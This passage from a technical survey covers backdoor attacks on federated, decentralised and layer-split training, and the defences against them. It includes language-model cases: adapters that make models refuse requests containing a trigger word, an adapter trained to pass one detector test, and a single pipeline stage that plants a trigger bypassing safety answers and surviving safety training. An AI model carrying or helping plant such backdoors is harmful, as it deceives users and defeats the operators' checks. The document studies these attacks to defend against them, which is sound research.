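An attacker could also try to stop training by submitting invalid updates. According to Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, RoFL has to abandon a round if even one update fails its check, because the masks cancel only when every update is included.

In their own system, EIFFeL, the clients check each other's updates:

1. Each client splits its update, and a proof that the update is valid, into shares for the other clients.
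2. The other clients each check their shares and report the results to the server, which uses an error-correcting code to work out the right answer even if some of them lie.
3. The clients add up their shares of the valid updates only, and the server reconstructs the sum.

This works as long as fewer than about a third of the clients are malicious. The server can enforce any rule that can be checked on one update at a time using public information. Besides a norm bound, it could require each update to have a certain cosine similarity to a public reference update.

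However, each client has to transfer a lot of data, 132 megabytes per round with 100 clients and 10,000 values per update. Roy Chowdhury and colleagues therefore compressed updates from a CIFAR-10 network with 273,000 parameters to 10,000 values, and accuracy fell by about 7%.

They tested EIFFeL against the same two backdoors on common inputs that Lycklama and colleagues used, with 5% of the clients malicious. Bell and colleagues write in their summary of these tests that norm bounding makes the gap between main-task and backdoor accuracy drop "from roughly 10% to over 80%", presumably meaning that the gap widened. Norm bounds work best against backdoors on common inputs.

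ACORN, by Bell and colleagues, keeps the pairwise masks of the 2017 protocol and uses a single short commitment for the whole update. The table shows how much data each client transfers when there are 1,000 clients, up to 5% of which may be malicious, and each update has about 262,000 values. Bell and colleagues extrapolated the figure for EIFFeL.

| System | Data per client | Effect of an invalid update |
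|---|---|---|
| No protection | 0.7 MB | Enters the sum |
| Secure aggregation without checks | 1.0 MB | Enters the sum |
| RoFL | More than 51 MB | Stops the round |
| EIFFeL | 240 GB | The server leaves it out |
| ACORN-detect | 1.0 MB | Stops the round |
| ACORN-robust | 1.4 MB | The server leaves it out |

ACORN-detect therefore adds almost no data to what secure aggregation already requires. The client still has to compute the proof, which takes up to 80 seconds on a laptop for 250,000 values.

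In ACORN-robust, two clients that share a mask must each commit to it. If the commitments differ, the server knows that one of the two cheated and can find out which. The number of message rounds needed to find all the cheaters grows logarithmically with the number of clients. *Armadillo* offers similar protection in a constant number of rounds. These systems make a norm bound much easier to enforce, but no more effective against an attacker whose updates stay within it.

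### Splitting updates between two servers

The checks become faster with two servers that do not collude. In *ELSA* (Rathee, Shen and colleagues), each client splits every number in its update into two numbers that look random. For example, it might split 3 into 60 and 43, which add up to 103, or 3 modulo 100. Each server receives one number from each pair, which reveals nothing about the update on its own. Together, the servers can check the length of the update and add it to the others without reconstructing it.

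Much of the work in such a joint computation is usually producing random numbers that satisfy certain equations. In ELSA, the clients supply these numbers and the servers verify them. Each client sends a single message and can then disconnect. ELSA was up to 305 times faster than RoFL.

Updates stay private as long as one of the servers is honest. But a malicious server can falsify both the length check and the sum, so protection against backdoors requires both servers to be honest. *SCIF*, by Su, Bangalore and colleagues, points out the same weakness in the related systems Prio, Prio+ and Whisper.

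Researchers disagree about how realistic relying on two independent servers is. Lycklama and colleagues report, from discussions with companies, that organisations have struggled to set up such arrangements even with help from an outside non-profit. Rathee and colleagues point to existing uses in Firefox telemetry and the analysis of COVID-19 exposure notifications, though both collect statistics rather than train models.

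### Comparing updates without revealing them

A norm bound can be checked on each update separately, but rules such as Krum compare updates with one another. In BREA, an earlier system that Roy Chowdhury and colleagues use as a baseline, the clients and one server jointly compute the distances that Multi-Krum needs. The server learns the distance between every pair of updates but does not receive the updates themselves.

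These distances can reveal individual updates. In the three-client example, suppose the server secretly controls client 1, whose update is 5. From the sum of 16, it can conclude only that the other two updates add up to 11. If it also knows that client 2's update is 3 away from client 1's and client 3's is 2 away, it can work out that client 2's update is 8 and client 3's is 3.

BREA is also slow, because each client helps compute all the distances. With 250 clients and 1,000 values per update, a round of EIFFeL took about 10 seconds, and BREA took 18.5 times as long. Other systems divide the computation between two servers, on the assumption that both follow the protocol.

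Private computation does not improve the rule itself, and Multi-Krum missed nearly all the edge-case updates on FEMNIST even when it could read them.

A simpler compromise is to aggregate the updates in small groups. With 100 clients in 20 groups of five, the server could compare 20 sums. A greatly enlarged update would make its group's sum stand out, and the server could discard that group.

A malicious update of ordinary size is harder to detect from group averages. Averaging five updates divides the malicious client's deviation by five, but reduces random differences between honest clients only by a factor of about 2.2, the square root of five. Each malicious client also contaminates its whole group's average. If a tenth of a large population is malicious, about 41% of groups of five contain at least one malicious client, and about 52% of groups of seven do. At seven, a rule that needs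 a majority of clean inputs becomes unreliable. Smaller groups avoid this problem but hide each update among fewer others.

### Testing the models instead

The server and the clients can still see the global model, so they can test it before accepting it. In BaFFLe, a defence that Andreina and colleagues proposed in 2020, a sample of clients test each new global model on their own data. Each client compares the model's errors on every class with those of earlier global models, then votes to accept or reject it. If enough clients reject it, the server returns to the previous model.

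Having clients test the new model and vote on whether to accept it is compatible with secure aggregation because the server needs only the votes. The main overhead is the extra testing. A client with photos of green cars might detect that the new model classifies them as birds, but a trigger such as a pixel pattern or a rare aircraft may not occur in any validator's data. Malicious clients can also vote. When the server does reject a model, it loses the honest updates from that round and still cannot identify who sent the malicious one.

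CrowdGuard, by Rieger and colleagues, uses trusted hardware to let clients help inspect individual models. The inspection runs in a protected area of a processor, which the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read. Software there runs a client's data through the other clients' models and looks for unusual activity in their inner layers. Only the verdicts leave the protected area, and the server can then exclude particular models. This recovers evidence that secure aggregation would hide, but everyone has to trust the hardware, and the inspecting clients need devices that support it.

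Homomorphic encryption also hides individual updates, because the server can add them while they are encrypted. *Defending Against Backdoor Attacks in Homomorphically Encrypted Federated Learning* (Mastour, Haidar and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for detecting triggers when the finished model is in use, rather than filtering updates. The defender first runs a small set of clean examples through the model to find "dormant" neurons, which ordinary inputs barely activate, and sets an activation threshold for each class. If a later input activates these neurons beyond the threshold, the defender rejects the model's prediction.

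Mastour and colleagues tested this method on a model with an attack success rate of 99% and a main-task accuracy of 90%, and detected all the poisoned images. That result is meaningful only alongside the share of clean images rejected, since rejecting every image would also catch all the poisoned ones. The method adds no work during training, but it leaves the backdoor in the model, so every user has to run the detector. Like fine-pruning, it might fail if the attacker trains the backdoor into more active neurons.

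### What deployed systems use

Bell and colleagues wrote in 2023 that large-scale systems were using secure aggregation for predictive typing and text selection, and that each sum needs 100 to 10,000 clients to be accurate and private enough. TU Berlin's *References & Further Reading*, an undated reading list for a course chapter, calls the 2017 protocol the production standard for privacy in federated learning.

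That protocol does not check the length of updates. An operator can set the clients' software to clip each update before masking it, but a malicious client can skip that step. Unless the operator adds one of the proofs or some other check, a scaled update enters the sum at full size.

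## Peer-to-peer training, divided models and jointly tuned language models

Peer-to-peer training, also called decentralised learning, has no server and no single global model. Each party, called a node, keeps its own model. In every round, a node trains its model on its own data, sends the result to a few neighbours, and averages its model with those it receives. A backdoor can therefore reach nodes that never communicate with the attacker.

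### How a backdoor spreads from node to node

Suppose four nodes form a line, A–B–C–D, and each model has one parameter. A is malicious and always sends 1.20, ignoring what it receives. The honest nodes start at 1.00, and in each round, each one replaces its value with the plain average of its own and its neighbours' values.

| Round | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
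| 1 | 1.067 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 2 | 1.089 | 1.022 | 1.000 |
| 3 | 1.104 | 1.037 | 1.011 |

B absorbs part of the change and passes it to C, which passes some of it to D. In practice, honest training pushes the parameter back, and the backdoor weakens with distance. Without that push, all three nodes would eventually reach 1.20. Gabrielli and Tolomei (2026), in *Optimizing Byzantine Node Placement in Decentralized Federated Learning*, observed this weakening on a ring of nodes, where the backdoor survived only a few steps from the attacker.

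In peer-to-peer training, an attacker has more weight in its neighbours' averages than it would have in a server's. If a server averages models from 16 clients equally, each client has a weight of one sixteenth. If 16 nodes instead each average their own model equally with those of three neighbours, the attacker has a weight of one quarter in each neighbour's average, and this share does not shrink as the network grows. The attacker may therefore not need to scale up its updates.

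*Your Neighbors Know* measured how far a backdoor spread in such a network, using CIFAR-10 and 16 nodes, one of them malicious. ASR rose above 80% among the attacker's neighbours and averaged around 60% across all honest nodes. The average was still 55% when the honest nodes rejected half of the malicious updates. It fell to 34% when they rejected three quarters, so a detector that misses one malicious update in four may leave a usable backdoor.

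### The attacker's place in the network

In *Backdoor Attacks in Peer-to-Peer Federated Learning*, Syros, Yar and colleagues (2023) studied which nodes an attacker should take over. In their main network, three of the 60 nodes were malicious and scaled up their updates. When the models were 90% to 93% accurate on handwritten digits, attackers at well-connected nodes were about twice as successful as attackers at random ones. Once accuracy reached 97%, the attack worked well from any position. Networks with a few highly connected hubs were the most vulnerable.

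An attacker who could observe only 20% of the network's nodes reached an ASR of 98% once the models had converged, compared with 99% for one who could observe them all.

Connections alone can be a poor guide to influence, because two well-connected nodes may reach the same neighbours. Gabrielli and Tolomei score a set of malicious nodes by how much weight honest nodes give them over T rounds. If W is the table of averaging weights, the entry of Wᵗ in row i and column k is the weight that node k's model has in node i's after t rounds of averaging. In the line of four nodes, B gives A and C gives B a weight of 1/3 each, so after two rounds A's model has a weight of 1/9 in C's. The score sums these weights over all malicious nodes and rounds 1 to T, then averages the total over the honest nodes. An attacker can compute it without training any models.

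Gabrielli and Tolomei tested the score with five malicious nodes out of 50 on MNIST digits. The table gives the average ASR among honest nodes after 30 rounds, without scaling.

| Network | Random nodes | Most connected nodes | Nodes chosen by the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-connected core with a sparse periphery | 17.0% | 50.4% | 60.6% |
| A few hubs | 19.7% | 49.6% | 59.5% |
| Links only between nearby nodes | 32.3% | 29.3% | 48.9% |
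| Ring of ten tightly knit groups | 38.6% | 37.0% | 44.0% |

The attackers' position mattered most in networks whose nodes differed most in their connections. Training lasted only thirty rounds, however, so the table may partly reflect how fast the backdoor spreads. In experiments by Syros and colleagues, the advantage of good positions disappeared with longer training, although their attackers also scaled their updates.

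The attacker's position can also make a defence look better than it is. BALANCE is a defence in which each node accepts only models close enough to its own. Gabrielli and Tolomei repeated a published test of BALANCE with the same network, attack and number of malicious nodes (four out of 20), but moved the malicious nodes. This raised the attack success rate from 39.2% to 99.8% on a random network and from 16.0% to 82.4% on a ring.

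### Neighbours who compare what they find

A node sees only a handful of models per round, so it has little basis for deciding which ones are outliers. In tests by Syros and colleagues, the trimmed mean left ASR at 100%, and a single clipping bound reduced ASR only when it was tight enough to lower accuracy considerably. They proposed two bounds, a tight one for neighbours' updates and a looser one for the node's own. This brought ASR to zero on digits with 96% accuracy, but they chose the bounds by trial and error, and the method did less well in later tests by others.

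*Your Neighbors Know* presents ARGUS, a detector for image models that uses the fact that all of an attacker's neighbours receive the same model. When a node receives a model, it

1. searches, for each class, for a small patch that makes the model assign images to that class, using at most one of its own images per class;
2. asks the sender's other neighbours what patches they found in the same model, if one of its own patches works on enough images;
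3. rejects the model if enough of them, usually at least one, found a similar patch.

The comparison is necessary because the search produces many false alarms on non-IID data. If a node has mostly pictures of birds, its model leans towards "bird", and its neighbours may find patches that exploit this. But those patches depend on each neighbour's images and look like unrelated noise, whereas a real trigger leads different neighbours to similar patches. On very uneven CIFAR-10 data, nodes that used only their own search rejected 82% of all updates. Comparing patches reduced this to 14%, about the same as for a perfect defence given the attackers' identities.

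The table shows results with two malicious nodes out of 16, using a moderately uneven split of CIFAR-10.

| Defence | ASR, CIFAR-10 | Main-task accuracy, CIFAR-10 | ASR, FEMNIST | Main-task accuracy, FEMNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.4% | 43.2% | 99.8% | 69.4% |
| Two clipping bounds | 24.9% | 38.4% | 57.7% | 68.0% |
| Multi-Krum | 15.1% | 47.4% | 0.0% | 73.2% |
| ARGUS | 1.7% | 53.3% | 0.0% | 72.8% |
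| Perfect defence | 0.1% | 54.7% | 0.0% | 73.5% |

These attackers were not especially stealthy. They ignored their neighbours' models to preserve the backdoor, so their models drifted away from the rest, which made Multi-Krum more effective. Without a defence, the attack also lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by more than 11 points.

ARGUS kept ASR below 7% in the main tests, which all used a square patch in the bottom right corner as the trigger. ASR was 13.1% when the trigger was a cross in the centre of the image. Giving each attacker a different trigger, or a piece of one as in DBA, should not help the attackers, because the neighbours examine each sender's model separately. ARGUS does not cover semantic triggers, such as a striped wall behind a car, because a small patch cannot represent them. Its search made each round take 3.7 to 9 times as long on the two datasets with the most classes.

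A node also needs other honest nodes to confirm a suspected attacker. On a ring of 16 nodes with two adjacent attackers, each attacker had only one honest neighbour, so no other honest node could provide that confirmation. These two neighbours had an ASR of 48.5%, while the other honest nodes averaged 5.7%.

### Language-model adapters

Searching for a trigger by adjusting pixels does not work for text. *Backdoor Mitigation in Decentralized LLM Fine-Tuning* (Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues, 2026) therefore introduces CHORUS, a detector for organisations that jointly tune a large language model to follow instructions. All nodes start from the same pretrained model and leave its parameters unchanged. Each node trains a small set of additional parameters, called an adapter, and exchanges only this adapter with its neighbours.

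The backdoor makes the model refuse any request that contains a trigger word. An attacker could use it to deny service on a chosen topic, and users might mistake the refusals for caution because language models also refuse some requests for good reasons.

The network had 16 nodes with three neighbours each, and one node was malicious. In four combinations of model and dataset, the attacker's neighbours had an average ASR of 48% to 63%, although they had never trained on a poisoned example. With Llama-2-7B-Chat and the Alpaca instruction dataset, the worst-hit honest node averaged 78% over three runs, compared with a refusal rate of 5% without an attacker. In one run with Qwen3-8B on the same dataset, the worst-hit node reached 100%. In the Llama-2 test, ASR stayed near its normal level for about the first 12 of 24 rounds before rising steeply, so an early check for unusual refusals would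 have found nothing.

CHORUS tests how each adapter behaves. In the refusal test, a node shows the received adapter a few example questions and answers. One example pairs a refusal with a question containing a rare word that the node chose. The node then asks a new question containing the same word. An adapter with a refusal backdoor is much more likely than a clean one to copy the refusal, even though the word is not the attacker's trigger. All neighbours of the sender share their results and vote. For example, if three neighbours get refusals on 60%, 50% and 10% of their questions, two are above the limit of 25%, so all three reject the adapter.

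The phrase test checks whether the adapter has memorised a refusal. The neighbours collect phrases that the adapter tends to produce, then measure how much more likely each phrase becomes after the adapter is given an example containing it. A clean adapter becomes much more likely to repeat an unfamiliar refusal, while a backdoored one hardly changes because it has already memorised the phrase. For one such phrase, the average log-probability per token rose by 1.07 for the honest node's own adapter and changed by −0.08 for the attacker's. A node rejects an adapter that fails either test, and stops using a neighbour whose adapters fail repeatedly.

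With CHORUS, the average ASR of the attacker's neighbours was at most 2.2%, and no honest node exceeded 10% in any round. CHORUS caught every malicious adapter and rejected 0.1% to 4.7% of the honest ones. AlignIns, which Biswas and colleagues adapted to work within each neighbourhood, rejected more than a third of the honest adapters and missed up to a quarter of the malicious ones.

The two tests complement each other. The refusal test works from the first round but weakens as the attacker's adapter memorises its response, whereas the phrase test needs several rounds to collect phrases. Used alone in the Llama-2 experiment on Alpaca, the refusal test missed about 10% of the malicious adapters and the phrase test missed about 8%.

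Biswas and colleagues also tried an attacker who trained its adapter to pass the refusal test. The adapter passed by round 15, but the phrase test still caught it. They tested this in a single run and did not try an attacker who trained against both tests. All the backdoors caused refusals, which both tests are designed to find, so the results provide little evidence about whether the tests would catch a backdoor that recommends a product or inserts a flaw into code. Screening also made training take three to four times as long.

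CHORUS assumes that more than half of every node's neighbours are honest, because malicious neighbours could otherwise win the vote. This is a much stronger condition than an honest majority across the whole network. If each node has three neighbours, two attackers out of 16 can violate it by taking positions next to the same node. In the tests with two or three attackers, Biswas and colleagues placed them so that no honest node had more than one malicious neighbour. Gabrielli and Tolomei's placement results suggest that attackers who could choose their positions would be a harder test.

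### Models divided by layer

A large language model may not fit on one participant's hardware, so pipeline parallelism divides it among several. Each participant holds a consecutive group of layers, called a stage. The first stage turns the text into lists of numbers, called activations, and passes them to the second, and so on until the last stage produces the output. During training, gradients travel back through the stages in reverse order, and each participant updates its own layers.

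A party that holds a middle stage of a divided model has much less control than a federated client. It sees neither the prompts nor the model's answers, and it cannot poison the training data. But the activations it receives depend on the words in the prompt, so its layers can still learn to react to a trigger. An earlier attack on pipeline parallelism corrupted the numbers passing between stages. This damaged the whole model, so the attack was easy to notice.

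Ersoy, Blagoev and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training*, showed that a party controlling only one middle stage of a divided model can plant a backdoor. They split a one-billion-parameter Llama model into four stages and trained it on financial conversations. The malicious party changed only its own layers. Adding the trigger to harmful requests reduced the share of safe answers from 80% to 6%, as judged by an automatic safety classifier. The model learned the financial task almost as well as it did without an attack, so a participant who monitored only the training results would probably not have noticed it.

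Ersoy and colleagues then gave the model further safety training, but the trigger still produced unsafe answers to about 60% of the harmful requests. Training on the financial data without any attack also left about 20% of the answers unsafe, so the attack did not cause all of the unsafe behaviour.

The attacker needs the original model and must know which layers it will hold. Participants would normally have the model, and an attacker who did not know which layers it would get could prepare for every possibility. Ersoy and colleagues describe the attack in their abstract as independent of the training data, but they tested it on one small model and one financial dataset. They leave defences other than safety training to future work. Rules such as Krum need several versions of the same layers to compare, so they cannot be used when only one party holds a stage. If several parties held copies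 of the same stage, they could compare those copies.

### Models divided by feature

In vertical federated learning, the parties hold different information about the same people or objects. A bank might know customers' incomes and a shop their purchases, while only one party has the labels, such as which customers defaulted on a loan. Each party processes its own features with its own part of the model, and the results are combined into one prediction. An attacker with only some of the features usually cannot relabel examples, because another party holds the labels. *BadVFL* (Naseri, Han and De Cristofaro, 2023) describes an attack that works around this by first inferring the labels and then planting the backdoor without changing any of them.

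*Batch Label Inference and Replacement Attacks in Black-Boxed Vertical Federated Learning* (2021) reports that a label-replacement attack had success rates above 90% in some tests while main-task accuracy stayed high. When the attacker amplified the attack too much, the backdoor still worked but the main task failed. *Cooperative Decentralized Backdoor Attacks on Vertical Federated Learning* (2025) finds that several cooperating attackers could succeed even when they inferred labels with limited accuracy, as on CIFAR-10. *Is the Trigger Essential?* (2026) proposes a backdoor for vertical training that needs no trigger.

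### Poisoned data among honest clients

A backdoor can also enter a jointly tuned language model even when every participant is honest. Clients often train on public or crowd-sourced instructions, and an attacker can publish poisoned examples for them to collect. Zhao, Hu and Liu (2026) studied this in *Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective*, using ten clients, a server and two seven-billion-parameter language models.

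Averaging offers little protection if many clients have poisoned data. Suppose poisoned examples make a client raise some parameter by 0.02. If one client in ten has them, the average rises by only 0.002, but if all ten do, it rises by 0.02.

Zhao and colleagues report an attack success rate (ASR) of over 85% with less than 10% of the training data poisoned and the poisoned examples spread across the clients. When they spread these examples evenly, poisoning 2% of the data gave an ASR above 70%, and poisoning 6% gave about 95%. Main-task accuracy fell only slightly. With the poisoning rate fixed at 10%, ASR rose from below 1% when one client in ten was affected to above 60% when four in ten were.

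To describe this build-up, Zhao and colleagues split each global update into a part p that points in the backdoor's direction and a remainder r, and compute

‖p‖² / ‖r‖²

If the global update is (3, 1) and the backdoor lies along the second coordinate, the ratio is 1/9. They estimate the backdoor's direction by subtracting the average update of clean clients from that of affected clients. The ratio was highest when about half the clients were affected. They attribute its decline beyond that point to the small number of clean clients left for the estimate, not to a weaker backdoor. A server could not use the ratio computed this way for detection, because it does not know which clients are affected.

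The experiments support a narrower conclusion than the abstract's claim that existing defences are fundamentally ineffective against scattered poison. Krum and FreqFed, which looks for unusual frequency patterns in updates, kept ASR close to zero while fewer than half of the clients were affected. Both failed once most clients were affected, because the poisoned updates were then the normal ones. FoundationFL, which adds artificial updates before applying a robust rule, let ASR rise even when most clients were clean. Zhao and colleagues suggest that clients screen their data before training. Malicious clients would ignore this, but honest clients have good reason to do it.

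## Whether laboratory attacks would work in deployed systems

Researchers mostly test federated backdoors in simulations, and the simulated attacker is usually much stronger than someone who has infected a few phones. In BackFed, the attacker controls 10% of the clients. *Hammer and Anvil* (2025) uses 20 clients, up to eight of them malicious. Lian and colleagues found that most of the studies they reviewed report how many clients the attacker controls but not how many of those take part in each round.

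Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021), in *Back to the Drawing Board*, estimate far lower practical limits on the share of clients an attacker could control in a large deployment. They put the limit at 0.1% for an attacker who only poisons data, and at 0.01% for one who alters the updates themselves and so has to break into each device. These figures come from surveys and discussions among experts, not from counts of compromised devices.

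### How often an attacker would take part

Suppose a server samples 100 clients per round from a population of one million, of which 100 (0.01%) are malicious. The chance that a round includes at least one malicious client is 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰, or about 1%. The table shows how this chance changes with the number of malicious clients.

| Malicious clients | Share of the population | Rounds with at least one | Malicious updates in 2,000 rounds |
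|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01% | 1.0% | 20 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 9.5% | 200 |
| 10,000 | 1% | 63% | 2,000 |
| 100,000 | 10% | Almost all | 20,000 |

Sampling more clients per round would make attackers appear more often, but each would have less weight in the average.

BackFed's attacker sends about 300 updates in 300 rounds on CIFAR-10. An attacker controlling 0.01% of clients would need about 30,000 rounds to send as many. Avent and colleagues give 500 to 10,000 rounds as typical for training on phones, and in that time the attacker could expect to send between 5 and 100 updates, each with a weight of 1%.

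This makes a slow attack difficult. Without scaling, an attacker needs 69 updates of that weight to move the model halfway to the backdoored one, even if honest clients never undo any of the change. At one malicious update every 100 rounds, this would take about 6,900 rounds, and honest training would have about 100 rounds after each update to reverse its effect. A backdoor triggered by inputs that honest clients never hold would have the best chance of lasting.

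Model replacement needs only one malicious update, and even in 500 rounds, the chance that the server samples at least one of the 100 malicious clients is over 99%. Their small share of the client population therefore does little to prevent this attack unless the server also limits the length of updates. The attacker's main difficulty would be timing, because the server chooses the round and an early backdoor may fade before training ends. The chance that the server samples a malicious client in the last 100 rounds is about 63%.

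Attacks that need several malicious clients in the same round, as DBA may, are much less practical. Chen and colleagues consider a server that samples 10 of 100 clients each round. To get at least four malicious clients into 99% of rounds, the attacker would have to control about 70 of the 100.

### Other differences between experiments and deployments

*Towards Federated Learning at Scale* (Bonawitz, Eichner and colleagues, 2019) describes the system Google built for Android phones. A phone offers to take part only when it is idle, charging and on an unmetered network such as Wi-Fi. The server picks a few hundred of the available phones at random and tells the others when to try again, so an attacker who keeps a phone available still cannot make the server choose it.

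Shejwalkar and colleagues point out that phones do not use the model still in training for everyday predictions. An attacker sees the current model only when the server samples a phone the attacker has broken into. If this happens once in 100 rounds, a trigger optimised against the last model the attacker saw may be out of date. The attacker could still compute an adversarial perturbation against the released model.

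Before releasing a model, engineers usually train several versions and choose among them, according to Avent and colleagues. An attacker might therefore plant a backdoor in a version that nobody uses. The engineers then compare the chosen model with the one already in use on some users' devices and release it in stages. These checks can reveal a fall in accuracy, but they are unlikely to reveal a backdoor if ordinary users seldom produce the trigger.

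Many experiments also start with a model that has already converged. Backdoors are easier to plant in such a model and last longer. A model trained from scratch converges only late in training, but one that the operator keeps updating after release may stay converged for months.

Many attack studies use small images, such as those in CIFAR-10, while the best-known deployments predict words or recognise speech. Shejwalkar and colleagues note that the datasets in real federated systems are proprietary, so outside researchers cannot repeat their experiments on that data.

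### The argument that production systems are hard to poison

Shejwalkar and colleagues, two of whom worked at Google, base their argument partly on cost. An attacker could buy phones for about $25 each and remove their built-in restrictions, rent access to phones that are already infected, or infect new ones through a popular app. The attacker would also need engineers to keep the malicious code working as the target app changed. Someone who controlled that many phones could instead steal passwords or commit advertising fraud.

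The cost of controlling a given percentage of clients grows with the size of the deployment. In a keyboard app with a billion installations, 0.01% of the clients would be 100,000 phones, which would cost $2.5 million at $25 each. Among a million clients, 0.01% would be 100 phones and cost $2,500, while 1% would cost $250,000. An attacker who couldn't afford a given percentage of clients in a large deployment might therefore be able to afford it in a smaller one.

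Shejwalkar and colleagues also ran experiments with up to 34,000 simulated clients, with the server sampling 25 to 50 per round. Their attacks were designed to lower the model's overall accuracy, not to plant a backdoor. When the server used norm clipping, Multi-Krum or the trimmed mean, realistic shares of malicious clients lowered accuracy by at most one percentage point. In a 5,000-round test with 0.1% of the clients sending malicious updates, accuracy did not drop with Multi-Krum or the trimmed mean and dropped by less than five points with clipping. They conclude that defences that need little computation, such as clipping, are enough.

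Plain averaging also did fairly well, though the paper gives inconsistent figures. When 0.01% of clients send malicious updates on FEMNIST, accuracy falls by ten points according to the introduction but by about two according to the results section.

The calculation of how rarely attackers take part also applies to backdoors, but the accuracy results are much weaker evidence about them. An attacker who wants to lower overall accuracy has to work against every honest client's training, whereas a backdoor only has to change the model's output on certain inputs, which honest clients may not have. Shejwalkar and colleagues acknowledge this difference in an appendix, where they write that changing labels alone can plant a backdoor despite state-of-the-art defences, although the same method has no effect on overall accuracy even without a defence.

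The study measures damage by comparing the highest accuracy the model reaches in any round with and without an attack, so it can miss damage done after the model has peaked. Against plain averaging, the malicious client multiplies its update by an enormous number, such as 10²⁰, which ruins the model at once. In the FEMNIST test, the server would sample such a client about once in 200 rounds on average, so the model could reach its highest accuracy before the attack began. An operator would notice the ruined model and could return to an earlier version, but a backdoor successfully inserted by model replacement would give no such warning.

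For cross-silo training, Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that an attacker is unlikely to control a bank or hospital for long enough to interfere, because such organisations maintain their software professionally and have contracts with each other. They therefore tested only poisoned data from the organisations' customers or patients. With 50 organisations, the poisoned data had no effect on overall accuracy, even under plain averaging. The experiment does not show whether customers or patients could plant a backdoor.

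### Six backdoors under more realistic conditions

Chen and colleagues tested six backdoor attacks: model replacement, DBA, the edge-case attack, Neurotoxin, CerP and A3FL. The tasks covered images (CIFAR-10 and FEMNIST), text (news topics and film reviews) and tabular data (shopping histories and hospital records), though they ran CerP and A3FL only on images. The server sampled 10 of 100 clients at random, between 1% and 10% of the clients were malicious, and the malicious clients did not scale their updates.

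The researchers compared an ideal setting, in which clients had similar data and equally good devices and connections, with a practical one. In the practical setting, clients with slower devices made fewer training passes over their data, and those with poor connections sometimes failed to deliver an update. They averaged the attack success rate over the last tenth of training instead of reporting only the final round, and measured how much it fluctuated.

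In the ideal setting, several attacks came close to 100% on many datasets. In the practical setting, results varied widely:

- On the hospital records, the edge-case attack remained effective, while DBA, model replacement and Neurotoxin did much worse.
- On the shopping histories, DBA reached a high ASR at one share of malicious clients, but main-task accuracy collapsed at the same share.
- On CIFAR-10 and both text datasets, several attacks still had a high ASR.

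Increasing the number of malicious clients did not always strengthen the backdoor. Chen and colleagues conclude that backdoors are still a real threat, but less uniform and less stable than most studies suggest.

Their attacker is still far stronger than the one Shejwalkar and colleagues consider realistic, since even 1% of clients is 100 times the 0.01% limit. In a 500-round text task, a single malicious client out of 100 would send about 50 updates, each with roughly a tenth of the weight in its round. In the example with a million clients, the attacker would send about five updates over 500 rounds, each with a hundredth of the weight in its round.

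In another respect, the test may underestimate attackers. Chen and colleagues rule out scaling because it can lower main-task accuracy and because more than half of the industrial platforms they examined do not use secure aggregation, so their servers could inspect the updates. But servers that can inspect updates do not necessarily do so. Of the 14 platforms and simulators in their survey, only three offer an aggregation rule designed to resist malicious clients. Scaling is also the defining step of model replacement, so the poor results without it are weak evidence about the original attack.

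Every experiment used FedAvg without a defence, so the study does not show which defences would work. It also changed the clients' data, devices and connections together, so the cause of the weaker results is unclear. The paper omits some settings of the individual attacks, such as the trigger and the share of poisoned examples. Lian and colleagues found that too little local training alone could make a split trigger fail, so poor tuning could also explain some of the failures in this study.

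### Errors in published attack code

Some published results are also too favourable to the attacker because of mistakes in the code. Dao and colleagues found that most attacks add the trigger after normalisation, a step that rescales an image's pixel values before the network processes them. A real attacker has to add the trigger to the image itself.

For example, suppose pixel values run from 0 for black to 1 for white, and the program subtracts 0.5 from each and divides by 0.25. The normalised values then run from −2 to 2. If the code adds a patch with a value of 1 after this step, the patch corresponds to a pixel value of 0.75, which is light grey instead of white. An attacker could still produce that patch, but no real image could contain a patch with a normalised value of 3.

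Dao and colleagues object that A3FL's code allows triggered images to have values between −2 and 2, when, they say, normalised values must lie between 0 and 1. They report that the attack became significantly less effective when they corrected this. Their objection is right if normalisation only rescales pixels to between 0 and 1. But if it then subtracts a mean of 0.5 and divides by a standard deviation of 0.25, the valid range is exactly −2 to 2, and researchers commonly normalise CIFAR-10 in a similar way. Limiting the values to between 0 and 1 would then allow only shades from medium to light grey, which would handicap the attack unfairly. Both A3FL's original results and the size of the correction are therefore uncertain.

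Two other errors favoured the attacker. The code for 3DFed weakened the detector DeepSight by miscalculating the distances between clusters, and the Neurotoxin experiments used the same poisoned data for training and testing.

These errors cast more doubt on particular numbers and comparisons than on whether the attacks work. A3FL, for example, still worked well on CIFAR-10 in BackFed's tests, though 10% of the clients were malicious.

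### Conditions that favour an attacker

A small share of malicious clients may be enough for some attacks. *DOPA* (2025) reports success rates of 70% to 100% in most of its tests with a single malicious client that took part only occasionally. How realistic this setup is depends on the number of other clients, since one client in 100 is a much larger share than one phone in a million.

Continuous training gives the attacker more opportunities. If a server completes 500 rounds a day and 1% of them include a malicious client, the attacker takes part in about five rounds a day. Honest clients also send more updates, so continuous training mainly helps attacks that scale up their malicious updates and backdoors that honest training does not erase.

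In cross-silo training, random sampling offers little or no protection, because every organisation may take part in every round. Contracts may deter a malicious member, but Lian and colleagues regard colluding organisations as realistic attackers.

An attacker may be able to add fake clients instead of compromising real users' devices, a distinction Nakada and colleagues draw. *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency* (2025) assumes one fake client for every five genuine ones, which would mean 200,000 fake clients in a system with a million genuine ones. This would be expensive if each fake client needed its own phone, but much cheaper if the server accepted any program that followed the protocol, because one computer could then run many of them.

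Shejwalkar and colleagues assume that production systems keep fake clients out, and argue that an operator who cannot keep them out should fix that before using federated learning. Google's system uses Android's attestation service, which helps confirm that a phone and its software are genuine. Bonawitz and colleagues say this gives "some protection" against poisoning by compromised devices. They do not say how to handle content farms, where people could use many genuine phones to feed a model misleading data.

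### Evidence from real systems

Neither Shejwalkar and colleagues nor Chen and colleagues document a backdoor in a deployed federated system. The 2026 study's experiments are simulations, although its title refers to federated learning "in the wild". The experiments show how attacks behave under certain conditions, but not how often anyone attempts them.

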